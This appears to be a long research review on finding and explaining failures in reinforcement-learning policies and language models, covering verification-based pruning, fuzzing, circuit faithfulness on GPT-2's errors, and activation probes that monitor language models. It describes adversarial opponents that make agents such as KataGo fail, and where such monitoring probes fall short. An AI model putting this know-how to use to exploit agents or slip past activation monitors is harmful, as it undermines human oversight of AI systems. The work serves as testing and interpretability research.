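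Twelve states are also very few for estimating correlations. A correlation from n independent states differs from zero at the 5% level only if

|r| > t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where t is about 2.23 for 12 states and 1.97 for 206. The thresholds are 0.58 and 0.14. A network with 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, so about 250 pairs of unrelated neurons would pass the threshold by chance. Successive states on a taxi's route resemble each other, which makes chance correlations more common still. None of this matters for describing the first job, because the checker listed all of its states and the correlations among them are exact. It matters when a researcher treats the graph as a map of how the network is organised.

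The 97% overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. If each graph had one large community with 90% of the neurons and a small one with the rest, two unrelated divisions would still agree on 82% of neurons (0.9² + 0.1²). Splitting the 206 states at random and comparing the two halves would show how much overlap to expect when the sets don't differ meaningfully.

The pruning check tests inputs, so it provides little evidence about the ranking of hidden neurons. It also partly contradicts the ranking of inputs. PageRank placed the number of completed jobs among the most important inputs for the first job, but that number is 0 until the job is over. Disconnecting an input has the same effect as setting it to 0, so removing this one can't change how the taxi drives during the first job. The other two inputs must therefore account for the whole fall from 1 to 0.

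Setting an input to 0 also replaces the removed information with a specific value, which for the fuel level means an empty tank. In the made-up fragment, A and B would then always be 0, and neuron C would be 1 whenever a passenger was on board. The taxi would keep turning back to the gas station and never deliver anyone, even with a full tank. A fall to zero could therefore come from the false fuel level rather than from missing information.

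Gross and Spieker came closer to studying failures in a short test on a cleaning robot, whose network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons. They compared the states for running out of energy (probability 0.6) with those for switching rooms wrongly (probability 0.02). The communities overlapped by 95%, and the ranking of the inputs was the same. However, both sets concern undesirable events, so the test has no set of passing states to compare with the failures.

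### Removing an input and checking the policy again

The pruning check comes from *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024). The method computes the exact probability of an outcome, removes some of the network's connections, rebuilds the set of states the altered policy can reach, and computes the probability again. It rebuilds the set because the altered policy may act differently and so reach different states.

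The effect of removing an input varied widely. An agent that had to avoid collisions for 100 steps succeeded with probability 0.68, which fell to 0.25 without its x-coordinate. A taxi still finished two jobs with probability 1 without the x-coordinate of the passenger's location. Gross and Spieker also removed connections from individual layers of the taxi network and found that early layers weren't consistently more important than later ones. The same procedure could test whether the policy needs the hidden neurons that PageRank ranks highest, which a correlation can't show.

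Two later case studies apply this approach to larger problems. The first, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), examines a policy that chooses doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The environment is a benchmark that groups the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients into 716 clinical states, and Gross notes that it isn't meant to guide medical practice. Under the policy, patients survive with probability 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in this model. The worst possible policy would achieve 0.633.

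The policy's results are perfect, but Gross concludes that it mostly continues or adjusts the previous dose and makes little use of the patient's condition, which might fail with patients whose previous dose doesn't reflect their condition. When Gross shuffled the values of one input at a time between states and counted how often the chosen action changed, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Disconnecting that input also reduced survival more than disconnecting any other.

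The network may instead use the previous dose mainly to tell the states apart. It only receives 716 different sets of clinical values, and Gross trained it to imitate an optimal policy on exactly those states. Either way, the policy could do badly on new patients, and checking every reachable state would not reveal this, because those patients aren't in the model.

In the second, *COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Platelet Inventory Management* (2026), Gross examined a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, so ordering too many wastes them, but ordering too few can leave patients without any. In the check for shortages, the policy reached 5,209 of the model's 1.7 million states and had a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps, or about 100 days. Disconnecting the inputs for the two freshest age groups of platelets raised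 this probability more than disconnecting any other input.

Gross also found that about half of the shortages (1.5 percentage points of the 2.9%) happen without warning, as the stock falls from at least five units to zero in a single day. A researcher could separate these failing paths from the rest to avoid averaging over different failures. However, this split is based on stock levels, so it doesn't show whether the network also treats the two situations differently.

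The platelet policy is a better subject for studying failures than the sepsis policy. An optimal ordering policy would run out of platelets with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, so nearly all shortages under the platelet policy are avoidable. In the sepsis model, about 12.5% of patients die even under the best possible policy, so a path that ends in death isn't evidence of a mistake.

Neither study compares states on failing paths with other states, and neither records hidden activations. In the sepsis study, Gross ranked the inputs over all states together. A model checker could also compute each state's probability of ending in death, so a researcher could test whether the ranking changes with that probability. The platelet policy has few enough reachable states that a researcher could record its activations in all of them.

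### Activations in crashing runs

Pang and colleagues compared activations in failing and passing runs. Their fuzzer, MDPFuzz, had found crashes in five kinds of system, including two driving agents and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For each one, they recorded activations in runs that MDPFuzz had made crash, normal runs, and runs that began from a randomly altered starting state.

Pang and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together. Activations from crashing runs formed separate areas with a clear boundary, while those from randomly altered runs mixed with the normal ones. They conclude that the crashes trigger abnormal internal logic in the models.

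A t-SNE plot is weak evidence for this. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the size of a gap in the plot is a poor measure of the difference in the network. It also tends to group nearly identical points, and many of MDPFuzz's crashes may belong to a few families of similar runs. These families would form separate groups in the plot whether or not the runs ended in a crash.

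The randomly altered runs show that altering a starting state isn't enough to produce the difference in activations. They don't control for the search, which repeatedly selects starting states where small changes have large effects. A better control would be the runs that MDPFuzz kept for further mutation but that didn't crash. If their activations fell among those of the crashing runs, the plot would reflect how the fuzzer selects states rather than a failure.

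Pang and colleagues also measured the difference with a detector. They took 6,000 sets of activations, half from crashing runs, and clustered them to find the centres of the normal and abnormal groups. The detector flagged a new state as abnormal if its activations were too far from the normal centres. Its AUROC was above 0.78 for every model, well above guessing but less impressive than the clear boundaries in the plots.

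Even this figure may be too high, because the test data were a random 20% of the activations. A run lasts at least 100 steps, and neighbouring steps have similar activations. MDPFuzz found about 160 crashes for one of the driving agents. If the 3,000 abnormal examples for that agent came evenly from those runs, each run supplied about 19, and a random split would almost always put some of them in both the training and test sets. The detector would then be recognising runs from its training data. Setting aside whole runs, or families of runs with a common ancestor, would avoid this.

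The detector shows at most that activations differ between runs that crash and runs that don't. A driving agent heading for a fence receives different camera images from one on an open road, so its activations will differ even if every part of the network works correctly. To find the mechanism behind a crash, Pang and colleagues would have had to change the activations and see whether the crash still happened.

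In the MDPFuzz paper, researchers repaired the aircraft system without using the activations. They labelled the states in crashing runs by hand with the correct actions, then fine-tuned the networks on these and on randomly sampled runs. The number of crashes that MDPFuzz found in 12 hours fell from 139 to 29, and performance on normal runs barely changed.

### What the replication found

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, repeated the crash-finding experiments but not the activation analysis. Some of the errors they found in the original program still affect that analysis. In the test with cooperating agents, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so the stored state changed during the run. The fuzzer therefore mutated the final states of earlier runs, in which the agents had already failed or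 finished. Mazouni and colleagues conclude from the pattern of results that this error was present in the original evaluation. The activation plot for these agents may therefore compare normal runs with runs that began in very unusual positions.

They then rewrote the fuzzer from scratch and tested it on seven systems, with 5,000 runs for each method. It found more failures than random testing on six of them. The exception was a simulated moon lander that failed from only about 0.5% of starting conditions, even though a search should be most useful when failures are rare. A simpler version without the statistical test for new behaviour always found at least as many failures as the full version, and 175% more in the aircraft system.

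Mazouni and colleagues also plotted the starting states that led to failures. For the driving agent and the cooperating agents, random testing found failures spread over a wide area, while the fuzzers found them mostly in particular clusters. This supports the suspicion that the separate groups in the activation plots partly reflect where the fuzzer searched.

### How many crashes, and how many kinds?

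Kang and colleagues tested five fuzzers against random testing in July 2026, using a version of MDPFuzz updated to account for the replication. They ran each method for 12 hours per agent and repeated every test five times. To measure variety, they grouped the crashes by how the agent moved and counted the groups. The table gives the averages for a two-legged walker and a driving agent.

| Method | Walker: crashes | Walker: groups | Driving: crashes | Driving: groups |
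|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz, which searches for different behaviours | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model, which generates starting states with a diffusion model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz, which favours unfamiliar situations | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz, which stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

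MDPFuzz found the most crashes for both agents, but its 291 driving crashes fell into only two groups, while the 157 from random testing fell into about six. Two is probably the minimum, because the measure Kang and colleagues used to choose the number of groups isn't defined for a single group. The driving results also varied widely between repetitions. For MDPFuzz, the standard deviation of the crash count was 55% of the average.

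For the walker, random testing found thousands of crashes, covering about as many kinds as the best fuzzer found. A researcher studying this agent would gain little from a fuzzer, and random testing has the advantage of producing each kind of crash in proportion to how often it occurs under random starting conditions. A search is more useful for the driving agent, because simulation is slow and a 12-hour test allows only about 2,000 runs.

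Kang and colleagues examined four of the walker's crashes to check whether the groups were meaningful. They used an explanation method to see how much each input contributed to the policy's decisions at each step. The two crashes in one group had similar patterns of contributions, and both ended in forward falls after the robot lost its support at low speed. The two in another group were backward falls. Four crashes are too few to validate the grouping, but they show how a researcher could separate different failures before averaging their activations.

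The fuzzers also rarely found crashes from the same initial states, even though they all began with the same collection. Yet crashes from different fuzzers were similar enough that a classifier trained on one fuzzer's crashes could predict another's. Kang and colleagues trained the classifier to predict the walker's crashes from 25 steps of its observations and actions. When tested on a different fuzzer's crashes, it was right in 93% to 100% of cases, while always predicting "no crash" would have been right in about 70%.

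This classifier received no activations, which weakens Pang and colleagues' conclusion. If observations and actions are enough to recognise a crash, distinct activations don't show that anything unusual is happening inside the network. But the comparison is also flawed, because the crash examples were the last 25 steps before the fall, while the normal examples came from random points in successful runs. The classifier may only have learned to recognise a robot that was already falling over.

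Kang and colleagues showed the effect of the choice of fuzzer more clearly in a repair experiment, where they trained the walker further on crashes from one fuzzer and then tested it with all six methods. After training on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48% more crashes than before. Training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes, of which there were only 85, reduced the number found by every method, by between 2% and 80%. But the failure rate on a separate set of 1,000 random starting conditions stayed at 1.6%.

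A search can also look for variety directly, whether or not the agent fails. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used an evolutionary algorithm to choose starting states that show how a policy behaves. The algorithm favours runs that differ from those already collected, either in the ground they cover or in how certain the policy is of its actions. In grid worlds, the resulting demonstrations represented the policy better than those from random starting states. Altmann and colleagues judged the demonstrations by the agent's behaviour, not its activations, but a similar search could supply varied passing states to compare with a fuzzer's crashes.

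### Opponents that make an agent fail

In games, an opponent can lead an agent into states in which it fails. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing copies of themselves. In one game, the robot had to run past its opponent. The opponent often won without seriously trying to block the robot. Instead, it fell over and moved its limbs in ways that made the robot stumble.

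Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the robot's activations against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how unusual the activations were against other opponents. They were typical against other normal opponents and very unusual against the adversarial one. They were also very unusual against an opponent that moved at random, even though it beat the robot much less often. Unusual activations alone therefore don't explain why the robot lost. MDPFuzz's activation plots include no similar comparison with unfamiliar situations that cause few failures.

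When the robot's observation of its opponent's position was replaced with a fixed value, the robot became far better at beating the adversarial opponent and worse at beating normal ones. Its losses to the adversarial opponent therefore depended on how it responded to that opponent's movements. The experiment doesn't show which neurons produced that response, but patching could narrow them down, with the fixed-position run as the control.

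The Go program KataGo has a failure that would suit this kind of study even better. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat that opponent. The opponent's most successful strategy is to get KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo usually doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

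The games show which positions KataGo misjudges, but not which part of its network causes the error. A matched control is easy to construct in Go, because changing a few stones can break the ring and leave the rest of the board the same. If KataGo then assessed the danger correctly, a researcher could patch activations between the two positions to find where in the network its evaluations diverge.

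## Does a circuit found on typical inputs explain the model's errors?

Language models let researchers study more directly how a network's failures relate to its normal mechanism. For one simple task, they have a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small and a rule that identifies every error, so they can check whether the circuit gives the same wrong answers as the model.

### The indirect-object task and its circuit

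The task, which Makelov and colleagues also used to test patching along a single direction, is to name the recipient in a sentence about giving. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In every template, the right answer is the name that appears only once. The specification is

score(recipient) > score(giver)

where the scores are the model's outputs for the two names. A prompt that breaks this rule is a verified failing state.

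Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small preferred the recipient in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which work in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it reduces attention to "John".
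3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also contains backup name movers, which take over if the main ones stop working, and negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit with mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over prompts with three different names, such as "When Paul and Lucy went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". These prompts have no clear right answer because no name repeats. In the full model, the recipient's score exceeded the giver's by 3.56 on average, and the circuit alone reproduced 87% of this difference.

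### Why average scores miss errors

If a model answers nearly all prompts correctly, an average over them is a poor test of whether a circuit reproduces its errors. Suppose the model's score difference is 3.5 on the 991 prompts it gets right and −0.5 on the 9 it gets wrong. A circuit that gives 3.5 on the 991 and +0.5 on the 9 reproduces none of the errors. Its average is 3.473 and the model's is 3.464, so the circuit is almost perfect by this measure.

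Some researchers also remove the errors before they look for a circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes filtering the indirect-object dataset to keep only the prompts the model gets right. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, advise that a model should generally perform a task well before anyone analyses its mechanism. But a circuit found this way may leave out whatever causes the errors.

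### The circuit's worst cases

One way to find what a circuit leaves out is to look for the inputs on which it differs most from the model. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits, measuring the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ_w M(w) · log( M(w) / C(w) )

M(w) and C(w) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to the next word w. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If the model is certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about 0.6%.

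For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, giving a million pairs. The corrupted prompt in each pair supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. They then repeated the test with pairs matched as in the original datasets. For the indirect-object task, this meant that both prompts mentioned the same place and object.

| Task | Any pairing: mean | Any pairing: worst | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: worst |
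|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Next argument in Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Much of the indirect-object circuit's poor average came from the unmatched places and objects. Matching them reduced the average by almost 90%, but the worst case was still 15 standard deviations above it.

The greater-than circuit was more robust. Its task is to continue prompts such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. Even in the ten worst unmatched pairs, the circuit's top answer was the same as the model's. Predictably, these pairs were the worst because the prompt allowed only a few numbers, while the corrupted prompt allowed almost any.

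For the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten worst matched pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, two of the eight possible objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects may activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The object may not be the only cause, because all ten prompts also used the same template and four had a giver named Rachel.

In all ten matched cases, the model gave the right answer and the circuit repeated the giver's name. These prompts are therefore counterexamples to the circuit as an explanation, but not failing states of the model. To learn whether the circuit explains the model's errors, researchers have to select prompts by whether the model answers correctly.

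### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, did so for several tasks. For the indirect-object task, they ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts and found 884 errors. They then calculated two scores for each circuit:

A_ok = P( circuit's answer = model's answer | model is right )

A_err = P( circuit's answer = model's answer | model is wrong )

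The table shows the results under mean ablation. A_ok is the correct agreement and A_err is the error agreement. Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit's average score difference matches the model's.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
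|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (the 26 heads) | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. It still agrees with the model on 98.8% of all prompts because errors are rare, so an overall agreement score would hide this disagreement.

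ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning are automated methods for choosing which connections between components to include in a circuit. Zhang and colleagues set all three to match the model's full output distribution, so the circuits' low agreement with the model on its errors doesn't come from an objective that rewards right answers. However, the model made errors on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used to find these circuits, so those errors had little influence on the average over prompts.

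The gap between the circuit's agreement with the model on errors and on correct answers depends on both the ablation and the task. When the replacement activations came from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, the manual circuit's agreement rose to 40.6% on errors but fell to 91.2% on correct answers. On the Python documentation task, where a small model was wrong on 35% of prompts, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers under mean ablation.

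A follow-up by the same group suggests that a better search wouldn't necessarily find a better circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size from four automated methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, a standard faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. This happens partly because ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because the replaced activations disrupt it less. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals, the ranking reversed in 96 of 100 selected cases.

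### Adding more errors to the discovery data

If the circuits miss errors because the data contain so few, a dataset with more errors should help. At 884 errors per 100,000 prompts, collecting 500 takes about 56,600 prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of giving errors more influence on ACDC:

| Data used to find the circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 98.7% | 9.3% |
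| Ordinary prompts, with errors given half the total weight | 91.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 errors and 500 correct prompts | 91.4% | 44.2% |

Both changes helped, and the set with more distinct errors did slightly better than the reweighted one. But on ordinary prompts, where correct answers outnumber errors by more than 100 to 1, the circuit from the balanced set would reproduce fewer of the model's answers overall. In 100,000 such prompts, it would reproduce about 310 more errors than the original circuit but about 7,200 fewer correct answers.

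A higher error agreement also doesn't prove that a circuit contains the cause of the errors. Any change that makes a circuit choose the giver more often will reproduce some errors. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues calculated the replacement activations from error prompts, which raised the error agreement, but adding a constant to the giver's score reproduced at least as many errors. The circuit from the balanced set needs the same comparison with an added constant before anyone treats it as an explanation.

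A circuit found on a balanced dataset can also combine several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed equal numbers of prompts from two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and remembering which object is in which box. The single circuit they found was about as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit, but 15% of its connections were shared only with the arithmetic circuit and 55% only with the box circuit. If right and wrong answers depend on partly different components, a circuit from a balanced set could combine those too. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group.

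But rarity can't fully explain the gap. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the discovery questions wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections still reproduced 80.3% of its right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Errors may also be harder to reproduce if the model scores one name only slightly above the other, because a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then reverse the answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct prompt on which the model had nearly the same margin, meaning its highest candidate score minus the second highest. The paired prompts could differ in every other way.

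For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, matching margins removed the gap. A circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of those with matched margins, compared with 54.9% of the errors. The circuit was unreliable on answers with small margins, whether they were correct or not. On the indirect-object task, matching made less difference. The manual circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors, so something other than a small margin must explain most of its gap.

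### Restoring the missing components

Zhang and colleagues next looked for the components that the manual circuit lacked. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one attention head at one kind of word position, such as the recipient's name or the end of the prompt. An automated search added them in small groups, and sometimes removed earlier additions, to maximise

J = A_err − 8 · max(0, L − 0.005) − λ · N

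L is the loss in correct agreement relative to the original circuit, N is the average number of added head outputs per prompt, and λ is a small penalty for each added output. A loss of up to half a percentage point is not penalized, but each further point cancels a gain of eight points in error agreement. This prevents the search from reproducing errors just by choosing the giver more often.

The search used 42,584 prompts with 463 errors, and another 17,416 prompts with 177 errors were used to select the final version, which had 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, this version reproduced 169 of the model's 225 errors (75.1%), compared with 32 (14.2%) for the original circuit. Agreement on prompts the model answered correctly fell by 0.41 percentage points to 98.9%, a loss of 106 correct answers. On another 5,200 prompts, it fell by 0.85 points, more than the search had allowed.

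Two controls make it less likely that the improvement came from size or a general preference for the giver. In the first, random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%, so adding random components helps, but not nearly as much. The second added a constant to the giver's score in the original circuit. When this circuit's correct agreement matched that of the extended circuit, it reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

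These results show that error prompts can reveal components missing from a circuit found on typical prompts, but not that error prompts were necessary for finding them. A useful further control would be to extend the original circuit by the same amount, using the same search to choose components that help it match the model on typical prompts. If this extension reproduced nearly as many errors, the original circuit's main problem would be that it was too small.

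### Where the wrong answers come from

Zhang and colleagues then traced the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced. One prompt was "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The model and the extended circuit output "Courtney", while the original circuit output "Sara".

An attention head weights earlier words by comparing a query from its current position with a key from each of those words. The original circuit lacked one computation that affects the name movers' queries and another that affects their keys.

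The queries depend on the inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the giver. In the extended circuit, information about the object, such as "bone", changes how the inhibition heads process the second mention of the giver. The name movers then pay more attention to "Courtney" and copy it. To test this, the researchers patched only the changed inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. The circuit then gave the wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts.

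They also replaced the object information in the added heads with information from a copy of the prompt in which the object was "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the test with the inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, which means that much of the object's influence passes through the inhibition heads. This fits the earlier finding that the circuit's worst cases depended on the object, which plays no part in the published three-step explanation. The experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters.

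The keys depend on how the model processes the recipient's name. The extension restores five first-layer heads that change the representation of this name, so the name movers retrieve it less strongly and the negative name movers more strongly. Both effects favour the giver. Patching the changed keys at the recipient's name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching the keys at other positions reproduced none.

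The two patches reproduced 120 and 35 errors, 155 in total, so there must be at least 18 prompts on which either patch alone produces the wrong answer. The analysis leaves out the 56 errors that the extended circuit didn't reproduce, which may have other causes.

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) also found errors that came from outside the reliable mechanism, in a different task. It examined how seven language models close parentheses in short pieces of code. In CodeLlama-7B, one attention head favoured the right number of parentheses almost every time, while the full model averaged 96% accuracy. Other components favoured wrong answers and sometimes outweighed the reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to about 100%. A circuit with only the reliable components would do the task well but couldn't explain the mistakes.

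### Natural errors and constructed ones

The 884 errors came from random prompts, so they show how often each kind of error occurs under these templates. Failures found by a search may have other causes. Wang and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to write prompts that should confuse the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary something, so that both names appeared twice. The error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the increase. At a 23.4% error rate, collecting 500 errors takes about 2,100 prompts.

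The circuit doesn't explain these failures well either. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested it on similar prompts. When the recipient's name appeared twice, the average score difference was 2.12 in the model and 2.72 in the circuit. When it appeared three times, the difference was 1.23 in the model and 3.17 in the circuit. The circuit therefore favoured the right answer more strongly than the model did, even though its supposed method, removing every repeated name, should have failed on these prompts.

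Nainani and colleagues traced this to the mean ablation. The published circuit's duplicate-detecting heads receive information only from the second mention of the giver, and the ablation replaces the information from the other names with averages. The inhibition heads therefore always suppress the giver. The full model keeps the information from the other names, which leads one inhibition head to divide its attention between the two repeated names.

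In both natural and constructed errors, therefore, the circuit lacks an input that pushes the full model towards the wrong name, but the input differs. The recipient's name appears only once in an ordinary prompt, so a second mention can't have caused any of the 884 natural errors. A researcher who found a circuit from the constructed failures, which are much easier to collect, might explain a kind of error that never occurs in the original task. Running the extended circuit on the constructed prompts would show whether the components behind the natural errors also contribute to the constructed ones.

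## Do adversarially found examples train better probes than broad samples?

In the indirect-object task, adding more of the model's errors to the data produced a circuit that reproduced more errors but fewer correct answers. Researchers who train probes face a similar choice between collecting examples that the current probe gets wrong and spending the same effort on many kinds of ordinary examples. In the most direct comparison, a study of probes that monitor language models, the best broad dataset beat the adversarial ones for all three concepts, although adversarial examples helped a lot with one.

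### How many examples does a probe need?

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT to recognise whether a situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Four other language models wrote the training conversations. The probes were tested on 14 sets of held-out conversations, four for each of the first two concepts and six for the third. For example, one high-stakes set contains medical transcripts, and one instruction set contains dialogues in which the bad reply answers the previous question again.

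Probes trained on the test distributions reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 for every concept, so the activations contain the necessary information and any shortfall in other probes comes from their training data. The table gives the average AUROC over the four generating models when their prompts described the kinds of conversation in the tests.

| Training examples | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Follows instruction |
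|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 350 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The first two probes improve little after 80 examples, while the instruction probe keeps improving up to 590. To compare such learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC with n training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve is heading for, and k is its steepness. The remaining number, m, is the half-gain size, the number of examples that gives the probe half of its total gain. Suppose two curves rise from 0.5 towards 0.9 with k = 1. If m is 22, the probe reaches 0.81 with 80 examples. If m is 164, it needs about 590 examples to get there.

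Checkervarty found median half-gain sizes of 22 for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and 164 for instruction following. Individual estimates are much less certain. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval for m spanned more than a factor of ten.

The concept and the test set together explained 42% to 45% of the variation in half-gain size. The generating model, the probed model, and the amount of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. A researcher who measures how much data one concept needs therefore can't assume that another concept needs the same amount, even with the same model and kind of probe.

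### Does one kind of example cover the others?

Instruction following might need more data simply because its tests contain six kinds of conversation instead of four. Checkervarty checked this by training probes on three versions of the data for each test set: only the matching kind of conversation, the whole mixture, and the mixture without the matching kind.

Suppose a probe gets half its gain from 11 examples of the matching kind. If the other kinds are just as useful, 11 examples from the mixture will also do. If the other kinds are useless and the mixture has six kinds in equal numbers, the probe needs 66 examples, because only one in six helps. The ratio

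R = m_mixture / m_matching

should therefore lie between 1, when the kinds fully substitute for each other, and the number of kinds, when they don't substitute at all.

Checkervarty also calculated a transfer score, the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other kinds in the same dataset. Each table cell lists the result for generated conversations first, then for real ones. All the figures are medians, so R isn't exactly the ratio of the two columns before it.

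| Concept | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | Gain kept without the matching kind | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 95% / 95% | 0.98 / 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 90% / 76% | 0.86 / 0.75 |
| Follows instruction | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 5.3 / 4.7 | 67% / 51% | 0.80 / 0.59 |

All three concepts take about as many examples to learn for a single kind of conversation, but instruction following takes more for a mixture. On generated data, it needed about ten times as many mixed examples as the other two concepts, but only about 1.6 times as many examples of the matching kind. Checkervarty calculates that, on a logarithmic scale, poor transfer between kinds of conversation accounts for 79% of the gap on generated data and 66% on real conversations.

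This makes sense because the instruction concept puts one label on faults that have little else in common. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing a harmless request, giving a stereotyped answer, contradicting a supplied document, or answering an old question. A policy specification can also group different faults together. For example, the taxi might break its fuel rule by missing the gas station or by accepting a trip that is too long. If the network handles those two situations differently, failing states of one kind may be of little use for detecting the other.

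A researcher can calculate the transfer score before collecting more data. With K kinds of example and a transfer score of T, Checkervarty suggests estimating R as

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For real instruction data, K = 6 and T = 0.59 give an estimate of 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. Estimates were within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 test sets on real conversations, but only 8 of the 13 on generated ones. The method is accurate enough to choose between collecting 50 examples and 500, but not between 100 and 150.

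### Evidence for breadth from other probes

Earlier work on truthfulness suggested that new kinds of data matter more than extra examples of the same kind. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2-7B-Chat to separate correct from incorrect answers. A probe trained on one popular dataset was 82% accurate on that dataset but averaged 54% on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained on 41 datasets reached about 70% on the same eight, which came from tasks that the training data didn't include. Accuracy generally rose as they added training tasks, but 10 examples per dataset, or about 410 in total, worked about as well as 800.

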